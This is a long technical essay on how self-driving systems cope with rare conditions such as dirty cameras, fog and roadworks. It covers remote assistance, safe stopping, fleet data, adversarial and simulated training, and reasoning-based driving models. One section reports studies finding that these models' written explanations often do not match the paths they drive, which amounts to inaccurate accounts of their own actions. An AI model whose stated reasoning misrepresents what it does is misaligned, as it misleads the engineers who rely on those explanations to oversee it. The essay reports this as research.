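A driverless car can contact a person in an operations centre. Waymo's staff "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to a company statement in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). They give advice, and the car's software decides what to do with it. Only a US-based team that responds to crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car.

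Tesla gives its staff more control over its cars than Waymo does. TechYes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026) reports that Tesla's staff occasionally drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, which the company calls a last resort. Waymo's staff can only prompt a car to move at 2 mph.

Remote advice is most useful when the car's cameras show the scene clearly but its policy can't handle it, for instance at an unusual roadblock. If there is mud on the cameras, a remote assistant who relies on them has the same blocked view. At best, the assistant might recognise the mud, use another camera or suggest cleaning the lens.

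Delay also limits what a remote assistant can do. If the video takes half a second to reach the assistant and the reply takes another half-second, a car at 15 m/s travels 15 metres, plus the distance it covers while the person thinks. The car therefore has to slow down or stop by itself first. Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated seven US companies and found that these network delays vary and that companies appear to set their own limits.

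The number of staff also limits how many cars can get help at the same time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be plenty when problems arise independently, but if a storm blocked the view of 5% of the fleet at once, 150 cars would need help from 70 people. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies disclosed how often its staff step in, so it is hard to judge how close the service comes to this limit.

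Bad advice is another risk. Every company told Senator Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous instructions, but his office says that a federal investigation into an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim. A car with a blocked view would find it especially hard to check an instruction, because it may lack the information needed to tell that the instruction is wrong.

### When stopping is dangerous

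If nothing else works, a driverless car has to stop in a minimal risk condition. Stopping removes the danger of driving into something unseen, but the car can then obstruct others. It might stop on a railway crossing, block an ambulance, or leave its passengers in a motorway lane.

Fog makes a stop in the lane particularly risky, because the drivers behind may not be able to see far either. Suppose that one of them is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and can see 50 metres. If the car ahead has stopped, this driver covers 25 metres before reacting and has 25 metres left to brake. At 5 m/s², the speed at impact is

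$$\sqrt{25^2 - 2 \times 5 \times 25} \approx 19.4 \text{ m/s},$$

or about 70 km/h.

If the car ahead were still moving at 10 m/s, the gap would close at only 15 m/s. It would shrink by 15 metres while the driver behind reacted and by another 22.5 metres while that driver slowed to the same speed, so 50 metres would be enough to avoid a collision.

The car in front may therefore do best to continue slowly to a lay-by or an exit. With a one-second delay and normal braking, it can safely drive at 10 m/s if it has 20 metres of clear view. If mud blocks its forward view completely, no speed is safe, and it must either stop in the lane or steer towards a hard shoulder it may not see well. A side camera or radar that still works could make it possible to reach the shoulder.

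A sensible stopping plan therefore depends on the road as well as the sensors. On a quiet street at 5 m/s, the car can stop where it is with little risk. Before entering a tunnel or a long bridge with no shoulder, it might need to pull over at the first sign of trouble, while it can still see a safe place to do so.

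## Does adding rare cases to the training data solve the problem?

Slowing down, calling for help and stopping all limit the harm when a policy can't handle a situation. Developers would rather have a policy that can, and the obvious approach is to train it on the conditions it handles badly. Companies with large fleets argue that they can train on so many of these conditions that almost none will remain unfamiliar.

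### The argument from fleet size

Tesla made the boldest version of this argument on X, where it wrote that a person might drive half a million miles in 50 years and that its fleet covers that distance every 3.5 minutes. It concluded that Full Self-Driving (FSD), its supervised system, "can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". The post is the eighth of fifteen public statements listed in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA asks whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has.

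Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, estimates in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) that the fleet can produce 500 years of driving a day, most of it "boring". Tesla therefore looks for unusual clips rather than collecting everything. One example is a fire engine crossing the road, which any one driver rarely sees but some car in the fleet records every day. Elluswamy argues that training on many such clips makes the policy react early to danger and generalise to rare events. In his main example, a car ahead skids into a barrier, and the Tesla starts to brake before the impact, while the other car is still moving out of the Tesla's path.

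The two figures for fleet size agree. Half a million miles every 3.5 minutes is about 206 million miles a day, and 500 years is about 4.4 million hours. Dividing the miles by the hours gives an average speed of 47 mph.

The argument for adding rare cases to the training data is strong for single rare events. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that a crash happens about once every 535,000 miles in the US, and that 0.064% of crashes involve a tree. That is one tree crash about every 836 million miles, or 1,700 driving lifetimes. At average US rates, Tesla's fleet would have a tree crash every four days.

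A rare event recorded by the fleet becomes useful training data only if the company's software picks it out. That is harder for a muddy camera than for a fire engine, because a person driving by hand looks through the windscreen and may steer and brake as usual while the camera records mud. The driver's behaviour then gives no sign that the clip is unusual. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust are in the data behind its software for detecting poor visibility, a number that can't be inferred from the size of the fleet.

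### Varying recorded drives

Developers can also make new cases out of old recordings. An early example is ChauffeurNet, a driving policy that Waymo researchers published in 2018. The researchers took recorded drives, shifted the car away from its position at one point, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. This gave the policy examples of recovering from a drift, which good drivers rarely provide. They also added penalties for collisions and leaving the road. ChauffeurNet worked from an overhead drawing of the road and traffic, so the method changed the car's position without creating new camera views.

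*World Engine* (2026) describes a much more elaborate version:

1. A policy first learns by copying recorded drives. The software then gives it each recording again and checks whether its planned path would hit something or leave the road. The failures become the list of hard cases.
2. The software rebuilds each hard case in 3D from the recorded images, using many small coloured blobs that it can render from new viewpoints.
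3. A second network generates new behaviour for the surrounding traffic, such as a sudden lane change. One recorded case can produce hundreds of variations.
4. The policy practises on these by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying far from its original behaviour.

On a public benchmark of rare cases, doubling the number of ordinary recordings helped less than this extra training did. The researchers extrapolate that the extra training would remain competitive with about ten times as many ordinary recordings. They also applied it to a commercial system already trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving, and simulated collisions fell by up to 45.5%.

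The finding that ordinary recordings give diminishing returns is evidence against simply collecting more miles of driving, but not against Elluswamy's argument, which depends on selecting which recordings to train on. World Engine varies the traffic but keeps the cameras clean.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial methods create hard cases by making another vehicle behave dangerously, rather than relying on recordings to contain them. *VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in the CARLA simulator using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial vision-language model. Its software picks the vehicle closest to the self-driving car and uses a fixed table to choose a dangerous manoeuvre, such as braking suddenly if that vehicle is directly ahead. Gemini then edits the vehicle's expected path to carry out the manoeuvre, and other software smooths the path so that a real vehicle could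 follow it.

VILTA compared a policy trained on traffic from its own generator with two others in three simulated towns. In difficult traffic, the VILTA policy crashed in 34% of attempts on average, against 48% and 57% for the others. In normal traffic, it crashed in 21%, against 25% and 29%. The difficult test traffic came from the same generator, which favours the VILTA policy.

Training on more rare cases didn't always reduce crashes. The policy crashed in 50% of difficult tests in its training town when it trained on one difficult episode for every two normal ones, but in 27% when it trained on one for every four. These are averages of three training runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

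VILTA's attacker follows a fixed table, so it can't look for new weaknesses as the policy improves. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, in which the attacker learns too. Its ideal attacker would choose a path $Y$ for the other vehicle with probability

$$P^*(Y) \propto P_0(Y)\, e^{-J(Y)/\tau},$$

where $P_0(Y)$ is how likely the path is in natural traffic, $J(Y)$ is the total reward that the driving policy would earn when faced with it, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the attacker favours harmful paths.

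Suppose the other vehicle stays in its lane 99% of the time, which gives the policy a reward of 5, and cuts in 1% of the time, which gives it a reward of 0. With $\tau = 1$, the weights are $0.99 \times e^{-5} \approx 0.0067$ for staying in the lane and $0.01$ for cutting in, so the attacker cuts in 60% of the time. Once the policy learns to handle cut-ins, its reward there rises and the attacker shifts to other maneuvers. In practice, the attacker approximates this rule by learning from pairs of paths, ranked by which one would lower the policy's reward more.

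Chen and colleagues tested policies in simulated traffic based on Waymo's recordings. The table gives crash rates in percent, averaged over six reinforcement-learning algorithms. CAT is an earlier adversarial method, and one of the two they used for comparison.

| Policy trained on | Recorded traffic | ADV-0's attacks | CAT's attacks | Heuristic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 31.0 |
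| Heuristic attacks | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 27.9 |
| CAT's attacks | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 26.1 |
| ADV-0's attacks | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 21.7 |

The policies trained with ADV-0 did best in every column, including against attackers they had never trained with. On real recordings chosen for being dangerous, they had near misses in 63% of cases, compared with 90% for policies trained on recorded traffic. They still crashed in about one attempt in six, even without an attacker.

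The paper also proves a lower bound on the policy's reward in real traffic:

$$J_{\text{real}} \;\ge\; J_{\text{adv}} - \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\,V_{\max}\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here $J_{\text{adv}}$ is the reward under attack, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the attacker's traffic departs from natural traffic, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards. With the common choice $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction is about 140. Even a small departure of $D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.01$ subtracts 14 times $V_{\max}$, so the bound guarantees nothing and the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

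Both methods cover only the behaviour of traffic. VILTA's policy sees an overhead map, and the ADV-0 paper lists camera input as an unsolved extension. Adversarial vehicles can also behave in ways that no driver would, and *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that this often happens. A policy trained against such vehicles may learn to brake unnecessarily.

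### Generating what the sensors would record

A world model is a network that predicts what the sensors will record next from what they recorded before and what the car does. When connected to a driving policy, it acts as a simulator that generates every pixel. It could in principle simulate blocked cameras as well as unusual traffic.

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a system built on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. The system produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can control the car's actions or the layout of the road and traffic, or use a written prompt to control the whole scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. Because Genie 3 learned from general video, the system can show things that no Waymo car has recorded.

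Wayve, a British company, has built a series of similar models for cameras. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes one that can create a scene from nothing, continue a recording, or replace selected parts of it. Its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters and was trained on about ten times as much data, according to EVMagz. Tesla trains its simulator on the same fleet data as its driving policy. It replays old mistakes to see whether newer software avoids them, and it can edit a recording of an uneventful drive so that another vehicle cuts in.

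These companies have published little about how much their simulators improve driving. Waymo's post gives no measurements of this. Autonomous Vehicle International reports Wayve's claims that results from tests in GAIA-3 closely match those on real roads and that the share of synthetic tests the company has to reject has fallen fivefold. Both claims are about the quality of the simulated tests, not how much safer a policy becomes.

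Realism is also hard to judge from a video. In one of Tesla's replays, the simulator reproduced a pedestrian and a dog but left out a stop sign. Elluswamy pointed out the omission and said the sign wasn't the important detail. That was fair for a test of how much room the car gave the pedestrian, but a policy trained on many such scenes might learn to ignore stop signs.

Waymo's system can alter the scene in front of the camera by changing the weather to fog, rain or snow, or the time of day to night. None of Waymo's examples shows mud, ice or water on the lens. Developers could paste artificial dirt onto the generated images, as Valeo did to train its dirt detectors, but it would have to be more realistic than the artificial raindrops in Lambertenghi and colleagues' street tests.

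### Conditions combine

Rare conditions also occur together. Suppose engineers describe each situation by five factors, such as road type, weather, light, traffic and camera condition, and each factor has four levels. There are then $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. Six such factors give 4,096, and ten give more than a million.

A very large fleet can record more of the cases on this list than one might expect, but not all of them. Suppose that five unusual conditions each occur 1% of the time, independently of one another. All five would coincide for one second in every ten billion. Tesla's 500 years a day contain about 16 billion seconds, so the fleet would record the combination for 1.6 seconds a day. With a sixth such condition, it would record one second every two months, and the software would still have to find that second in the data.

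Real conditions aren't independent. Low sun and thick fog rarely occur together, but a wet road, spray from lorries and a dirty lens tend to, so that combination is far more common than this calculation implies.

Synthetic data can supply rare combinations, but only those that the generator can produce and that someone thinks to ask for. VILTA's table contains six types of manoeuvre. ADV-0's formula multiplies by $P_0(Y)$, so a path that is impossible in its model of natural traffic gets a probability of zero, however much damage it would do. A world model has a wider range because it learned from so much video, but an engineer still has to write the prompt, and striking cases such as elephants come to mind more easily than subtle ones such as a thin film of road salt that only matters when the sun is low.

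### How much a clean test record proves

Developers also need to check that the added training has worked. If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if $n$ trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

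*World Engine* reports a 200-kilometre road test in which the driver never had to take over. If each kilometre counts as one trial, the true takeover rate could still be as high as 3 in 200, or one every 67 kilometres. The simulated results are therefore much stronger evidence for the method than the road test.

To show that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Testing each of the 1,024 combinations separately would take about three million trials. Simulation can supply that many, but hundreds of variations on one recorded cut-in are not hundreds of independent trials of cut-ins in general. A policy that never fails in simulation may also still fail in conditions that the simulator gets wrong.

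Road testing must cover about 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that a policy crashes no more often than the US average of once per 535,000 miles. If the cameras are dirty for one mile in every 1,000, collecting 1.6 million miles with dirty cameras takes 1.6 billion miles of driving. Tesla's fleet drives that far in eight days. But only miles driven by the software count, a supervising driver may prevent crashes the software would have caused, and testing must start again after a major update.

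### Learning what the cases share

The best reply to this arithmetic is that a policy doesn't have to see every combination. If it can learn the effect of each condition separately, it needs examples of only the 20 levels rather than all 1,024 combinations. Even if pairs of conditions interact, 16 carefully chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of levels once. The number rises quickly only if three or more conditions interact, and covering every set of three levels takes at least 64 combinations.

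Tesla and Wayve both say their policies generalise in this way. In a second talk with the same title, in June 2026, Elluswamy said the first version Tesla shipped in China had trained on "literally zero China data", and he showed it driving on narrow mountain roads. Wayve has driven in more than 500 cities without training specifically for them, according to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, one of its investors. Driving in an unfamiliar city is an achievement, but neither claim comes with a failure rate, and both are mainly about new roads and local habits.

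Independent evidence is mixed. The policies trained with ADV-0 did better against attackers that were not in their training. For dirty cameras, the most relevant evidence is still Lambertenghi and colleagues' street test, in which training on artificial damage carried over to real damage, though only on one familiar street.

Tang and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether models need to train on rare cases. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020) found that a system combining several sensors could handle harsh weather absent from its training. *ROADWork* (2025) found that strong general-purpose models did poorly at roadworks until they were trained on them specifically. Mallak and Maalouf's experiments suggest that training on a wider range of conditions helps but does not fully solve the problem.

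Misleading cues, like the brake light in de Haan and colleagues' thought experiment, remain a problem even with data from a whole fleet. Elluswamy gives the example of a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking, and he calls finding the true cause among billions of inputs an "incredibly challenging problem". A more varied dataset should weaken that particular correlation, because it would include drives where branches shake and nobody brakes.

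Waymo, which has a large fleet of its own and a lead to protect, disputes that data can make up for poor sensing. "The AI can only make sense of what it sees," Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Elluswamy answers that the cameras already provide enough information and that the difficulty is extracting it. He may be right about partly dirty glass, but more training data can't recover what opaque mud hides from a camera.

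## Can pretrained models and explicit reasoning supply a driver's background knowledge?

Most drivers who come to a flooded street have never driven into a flood, but they have seen floods on the news and know that the water may be deep. A learned driving policy trained only on driving recordings lacks this knowledge unless the recordings contain floods.

Some researchers therefore build driving policies from models pretrained on huge collections of images and text. A policy trained from scratch must learn from driving recordings both what a flood looks like and that the car should stop for one. A pretrained model may already recognise a flood, a fallen road sign or mud on a lens, so it might need only enough driving examples to connect these with braking.

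The simplest way to use a pretrained model's knowledge is to reuse its features. In Mallak and Maalouf's simulated drives, this raised a transformer's success rate in unfamiliar environments from 57% to 88%. A model can also reason in words before it acts, for example by writing that the road is flooded and that it will stop. Or it can learn to predict how a scene continues, so that it keeps estimating where a lorry is after mud hides it from view.

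### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model takes in images and text, can reason in words, and outputs driving actions. It usually has three parts:

1. An image encoder divides each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
2. A pretrained language model processes these numbers together with the route command and often the car's recent motion. It can then write out its reasoning, one word or part of a word at a time.
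3. An action decoder turns the language model's internal representations into a path.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, describe a model of this kind called nuVLA. It starts from Qwen3-VL, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, and receives images from eight cameras, both current and one second old. Its decoder produces a five-second path by a method called flow matching. In the standard version, the training software blends a recorded path $y$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

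$$y_\tau = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau\,y,$$

where $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1, and the decoder learns to predict the difference $y - \epsilon$. If the noise puts a point 3 metres to the left and the recorded path puts it 1 metre to the left, the blend at $\tau = 0.25$ is 2.5 metres, and the correct answer is a shift of 2 metres to the right. On the road, the decoder starts from pure noise and applies such shifts in small steps until it has a path.

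Training can combine an error for the path with an error for the words:

$$L = L_{\text{path}} + \lambda L_{\text{text}}, \qquad L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_k \log p(w_k \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $w_k$ is the $k$-th word of a reference explanation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the text error. If the next word should be "brake" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the text error. This objective scores the explanation and the path separately. A model can do well on both even if its path doesn't depend on its explanation, because the decoder can also use the images directly.

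NVIDIA's Alpamayo models also combine written reasoning with a path decoder. Alpamayo-R1, from 2025, writes a "chain of causation" that links something in the scene to a driving decision. Such explanations are expensive to produce. According to Huang and colleagues' comparison of datasets, Alpamayo-R1's associated dataset has 1,700 hours of driving, but by October 2026 its public part had reasoning labels for only 2,077 separate moments. Tang and colleagues note that Alpamayo-R1's developers report that it generalises better in rare conditions. Other researchers have since tested later versions, Alpamayo 1.5 and 2, with and without their written reasoning.

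### Recognising objects without locating them

General pretraining is much better at teaching a model what is in a scene than where things are. Huang and colleagues tested this with 16,437 questions about recordings of rare situations. Without training on the dataset, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 69% of the multiple-choice questions about geometry correctly, but it gave an object's coordinates correctly only 2.4% of the time. It never predicted another road user's path over five seconds with an average error of one metre or less.

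Driving-specific training raised an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL from 41% to 92% on the multiple-choice geometry questions and from 0.1% to 46% on coordinates. The best model still predicted movement to within a metre only 0.2% of the time.

A driving system needs to measure how far away objects are as well as identify them. For example, a car that needs 22.5 metres to brake from 15 m/s can stop behind a stopped lorry 25 metres ahead, but not one 20 metres ahead.

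Pretraining also didn't remove the need for relevant driving examples. Huang and colleagues scored planned paths from 0 to 100 with

$$s = s_{\text{collision}}\; s_{\text{road}}\,(0.3\,s_{\text{progress}} + 0.2\,s_{\text{comfort}} + 0.5\,s_{\text{human}}),$$

where the first two factors fall if the car causes a collision or leaves the road, and the last measures resemblance to the recorded driver. nuVLA scored 65.0 after training on their recordings of rare situations, but 52.6 after training on NAVSIM, another driving dataset. Both versions had the same pretrained model underneath. When the researchers limited roadworks to 20% of the training clips, the best version of nuVLA fell from 73.1 to 68.1, although this also left it with fewer clips in total.

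Alpamayo 1.5 scored 50.5 without any training on this dataset. UniAD, an end-to-end planner that was trained on it and doesn't reason in words, scored 55.7. But the two were about equally good at avoiding collisions. Most of the gap came from how closely each model matched the recorded driver, so Alpamayo may have driven differently rather than more dangerously.

### Guiding a planner with words

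*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) splits the driving task between two copies of the same small pretrained model. The first receives the front camera image, the route command and a few recent readings of speed and heading. It describes the other road users and then writes an instruction, such as to slow down quickly and move slightly right. The second receives the image and the instruction, but not the description, and plans the path.

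Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite generated the training instructions by using the car's recorded speed and heading to add detail to simpler labels. So the training data brought some of the larger model's ability to describe driving into the driving model.

On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator, SteerVLA achieved a driving score of 90.7. SimLingo, a single policy built from the same pretrained model, scored 85.9. SteerVLA's two-part design scored 88.8 with SimLingo's original instructions, so both the design and the more detailed labels seem to have helped.

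The improvement was larger on 80 routes with rare situations, where the score rose from 83.9 to 91.9. Nearly all of that gain came from the 25 routes with roadworks, accidents or blocked junctions. The score rose from 62.7 to 96.5 on routes with roadworks but fell from 100 to 95 on those with jaywalking pedestrians. There were only five or ten routes of each kind, so one or two crashes can change these scores a lot.

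None of the eleven kinds of situation involves a blocked camera. Gao and colleagues also report that SteerVLA recovers poorly after a mistake. If it changes lanes too early, for example, it may end up in a position that was rare in its expert demonstrations. This is the compounding-error problem of behaviour cloning, which reasoning in words didn't solve.

HERMES uses a large language model in the cloud to examine images from eight cameras, describe the hazards, rate the risk and suggest a plan. Other software turns this text into lists of numbers, which a smaller planner combines with the images and the car's past motion. The planner gives the suggested plan a limited weight so that a bad suggestion can't outweigh the other inputs.

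Tang and colleagues tested HERMES open-loop on Waymo's recordings of rare situations. It had the highest average rater score of the five models they compared (7.39, against 7.17 for the next best) and led in ten of the eleven categories. On a separate validation set, removing the advice lowered its score from 6.81 to 6.21. Removing the car's past motion lowered it further, to 5.51.

The drop of 0.6 points probably overstates what the advice would contribute in a car, because people had checked all the advice in the training and validation sets. The advice for the official test set was unchecked, but the researchers didn't report a score without advice on that set. They also prepared the advice in advance, so the scores don't account for the time a car would spend waiting for it.

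### When the path contradicts the explanation

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, asked whether models act on the reasoning they write. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 nine-second recordings collected over two years in Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. The team looked for roadworks, closed roads, accidents, heavy rain, snow, darkness and overtaking at more than 100 km/h, and also included some ordinary junctions. Each recording has six camera views and an instruction, such as to overtake the lorry on the right. The team deliberately chose some instructions that the car couldn't carry out, for instance because of oncoming traffic.

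A model plans a path for the last five seconds of each recording. The multi-maneuver score compares that path with three reference paths for the same scene, which can include bad paths.

| What the planned path most resembles | Highest score |
|---|---|
| The expert driver's path | 10 |
| The same manoeuvre at the wrong speed | 7 |
| A reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction | 4 |
| None of the reference paths | 3.5 |
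| Leaving the road without a crash | 1 |
| A crash | 0 |

For the useful manoeuvres, the software multiplies the reference's score by the path's similarity to it. A path 75% similar to the wrong-speed reference, which scores 7, gets 0.75 × 7, or 5.25. Jerky or winding paths lose up to two points.

The test is open-loop, but in a check on simulated drives, its score correlated more strongly with a closed-loop driving score (0.59) than simple distance from the expert's path did (−0.45). A correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the closed-loop score.

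The table shows the mean scores on the 400 test recordings. None of the models had trained on the dataset. The last three columns apply only to models that reason in words.

| Model | Mean score | Score with reasoning removed | Score when software carries out the written actions | Recordings where the path matched all written actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | 2.74 | – | – | – |
| UniAD | 3.29 | – | – | – |
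| DMAD | 3.52 | – | – | – |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.90 | 29% |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 | 4.42 | 39% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 | 4.30 | 16% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 | 4.69 | 14% |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare situations. Three of the four reasoning models beat all the non-reasoning models, but the fourth, AutoVLA, scored below both UniAD and DMAD. Alpamayo 2 had a substantial lead, but its median score was only 3.5, the score for a path that matches no reference. Its mean of about 5.06 is the same as if 24% of its paths had been perfect and the rest had matched no reference.

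To check whether the paths followed the reasoning, the researchers divided each plan into its first three seconds and its last two. For each part, a small language model classified the steering and acceleration described in the reasoning, and fixed rules classified those in the path. The last column counts only the recordings where both steering and acceleration matched in both parts.

That is a strict test. Alpamayo 2's individual actions matched 56% of the time, so if the matches were independent, all four would match only 10% of the time. Alpamayo also writes in its own style. An explanation such as "slow for the cyclist" doesn't specify how the car should steer four seconds later, so some mismatches may come from interpreting incomplete text. When the researchers also accepted the second most likely reading, the match rate for individual actions rose to 67%.

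The results for general-purpose models are harder to dismiss. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 had to choose each of four actions from a fixed list and then write the path as coordinates. Their paths still matched all four choices in only 30% to 39% of recordings.

### Whether the words or the path were better

Wagner and colleagues then ignored each model's path and used a simple model of a car's motion to carry out its written actions. This improved the average score of eight of the ten models. They describe these eight as good planners with bad decoders. If they are right, these models already have useful knowledge about rare situations, and developers mainly need a better way to turn it into driving.

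Some of the improvement may also come from smoother and more typical paths, because the researchers had tuned the motion model on expert drives from the same dataset, while the decoders it replaced had no training on those roads. The written actions are also crude. When the motion model followed the expert driver's own actions, written with the same ten commands, it scored only 5.93 out of 10.

The two Alpamayo models, which planned best, did worse when software followed their words rather than their paths. When Alpamayo 2's words and path disagreed and their scores differed, the words scored higher only 38% of the time.

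Removing the reasoning made little difference to any of the four driving models, and three scored slightly higher without it. The researchers also increased the randomness of Alpamayo's writing until it produced gibberish, but its paths remained mostly sensible. Its decoder probably relies on the images and largely ignores the text. After a crash, an engineer therefore can't assume that Alpamayo's explanation gives the reason for what the car did.

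### Explanations as training material

If Alpamayo 2 scores 5.10 without its written reasoning, producing that reasoning can't explain its lead over DMAD. The two also differ in other ways, including their driving data and underlying pretrained model. Training Alpamayo to write explanations may also have improved the representations its decoder uses, even if the car doesn't need them while driving.

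Huang and colleagues tested this possibility more directly by training several versions of nuVLA on the same clips with the same design, varying only the explanations. All versions planned without generating text.

| Training labels in addition to the recorded path | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.0 |
| Objects' positions, distances and speeds | 70.6 |
| The driving decision and the reasons for it | 70.9 |
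| Both of these, plus the risks of alternative actions | 73.1 |

This is the best evidence here that explanations help, because the comparison holds nearly everything else constant. Another version wrote out its reasoning before planning each path and scored 70.2, slightly below the 70.9 of the corresponding version without written reasoning. A learner driver may similarly benefit from an instructor's explanations without having to repeat them aloud while driving.

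Not all of the gain comes from general knowledge. The labels for positions and speeds come from the car's own sensors, so they add driving data in text form. A language model drafted the reasons for each decision after seeing what the car did next, and people checked them. The test was open-loop, so it can't show whether the better paths would prevent crashes.

### Predicting what is behind the mud

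A model that predicts hidden parts of a scene needs to remember what it saw and estimate how it has changed. Let $b_t(s)$ be the probability that the road is in state $s$ at time $t$. After the car takes action $a_t$ and records image $o_{t+1}$, the updated probability is

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto P(o_{t+1}\mid s')\sum_s P(s'\mid s, a_t)\,b_t(s).$$

The sum predicts the new state from the old one, and the factor in front corrects the prediction using the new image. If opaque mud covers the lens, every state produces the same image, so the correction leaves the prediction unchanged.

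Suppose the last clear image showed a lorry waiting at a junction, and a waiting lorry has a 10% chance of moving off in any given second. After mud has covered the camera for two seconds, the chance that the lorry is still there is 0.9², or 81%. If the lens is only smeared with water, the camera might also pick up a red glow that is twice as likely if the lorry is still there than if it has gone. That raises the chance to about 90%. Engström and colleagues' simulated driver tracks hidden things in much this way, but its designers supplied the necessary knowledge by hand.

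A network could learn the prediction step from video, as the world models that generate training data do. Epona, a driving world model, had the lowest score of the seven driving models in the KITScenes LongTail table. That result shows that predicting video doesn't guarantee good planning, but it is weak evidence about how well such models handle hidden objects, because the test didn't block Epona's cameras.

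Most of the reasoning systems described here receive little information about what came before the current moment. SteerVLA receives one current image and past speeds and headings, but not earlier images or its own earlier descriptions. HERMES receives the car's past positions but only the current images. If a splash covers their cameras, neither system has any record of the lorry. nuVLA receives an image from one second earlier, but the splash would block that image too once it had lasted a second.

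Text could serve as a memory that takes little compute. A model that had written "lorry stopped 60 metres ahead" could read that note again after the splash. But HERMES prompts the language model not to introduce "unobserved information" when it explains its plan. This discourages the model from inventing obstacles, but also from mentioning a real one that the camera can no longer see.

None of the results described here comes from a test that masks the current image but leaves the earlier ones intact, so they can't show whether reasoning models keep track of hidden objects.

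### Recognising a dirty camera

A general model can probably recognise a photograph of a muddy lens. A driving model has the harder task of deciding whether a dark patch is dirt on the lens or an object on the road, and then acting on the answer. The results on KITScenes LongTail show that a model may write "the camera is blocked, so I will slow down" and still plan a path at full speed.

The published examples closest to this problem involve rain and darkness. Tang and colleagues show HERMES planning a smooth turn at controlled speed in heavy rain at night, and a steady path along a very dark, wet street. In the first example, HERMES's description correctly mentions the poor visibility. These are two selected examples without a success rate, and the difficulty in both is weather and light rather than dirt on the lens.

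Huang and colleagues include a category for degraded perception in their dataset, but their main scores combine this category with all the others. They also kept only recordings in which the unusual condition changed how the car drove, for example by making it brake. This excludes any drive where mud covered one camera and the car carried on normally. A model also needs those recordings to learn which blocked views matter.

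### Reasoning at 15 m/s

Written reasoning takes time because the model produces it word by word. The table shows how far a car travels in that time and the highest speed from which it could stop within 40 metres, assuming that computing is the only delay and the car brakes at 5 m/s².

| System | Time per plan | Distance at 15 m/s | Highest safe speed with 40 m of clear view |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuVLA without written reasoning | 0.20 s | 3 m | 19.0 m/s |
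| nuVLA with written reasoning | 1.71 s | 26 m | 13.2 m/s |
| SteerVLA | 2.51 s | 38 m | 11.1 m/s |

The systems ran on different processors, and Gao and colleagues hadn't tried to make SteerVLA fast. In their simulator, the car received a new plan 20 times a second and didn't move while SteerVLA computed each one. SteerVLA's scores on rare situations therefore don't account for the time it takes to reason.

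Suppose a splash hits the camera when a stopped lorry is 60 metres ahead, and the system correctly remembers the lorry. If the slower nuVLA starts reasoning at once, the car begins to brake with 34 metres left and stops in time. With SteerVLA, the car would have 22.4 metres left and need 22.5, so it would hit the lorry at walking pace. If nuVLA first waited two seconds for the view to clear, the car would hit the lorry at more than 13 m/s.

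As with AutoAgent0's recovery model, a faster system has to handle the initial braking, and written reasoning is more useful once the car has stopped, for instance at the edge of a flood. Using knowledge learned in training takes no extra time, which is a strong practical argument for the version of nuVLA that doesn't write out its reasoning.

### How fair is the comparison with people?

No group of human drivers took any of these tests. On KITScenes LongTail, the driver who made the recording would score 10 because that driver's path is the standard. An equally good but slower driver might score 7. The gap between Alpamayo 2's 5.06 and a perfect 10 therefore doesn't measure how much better people drive.

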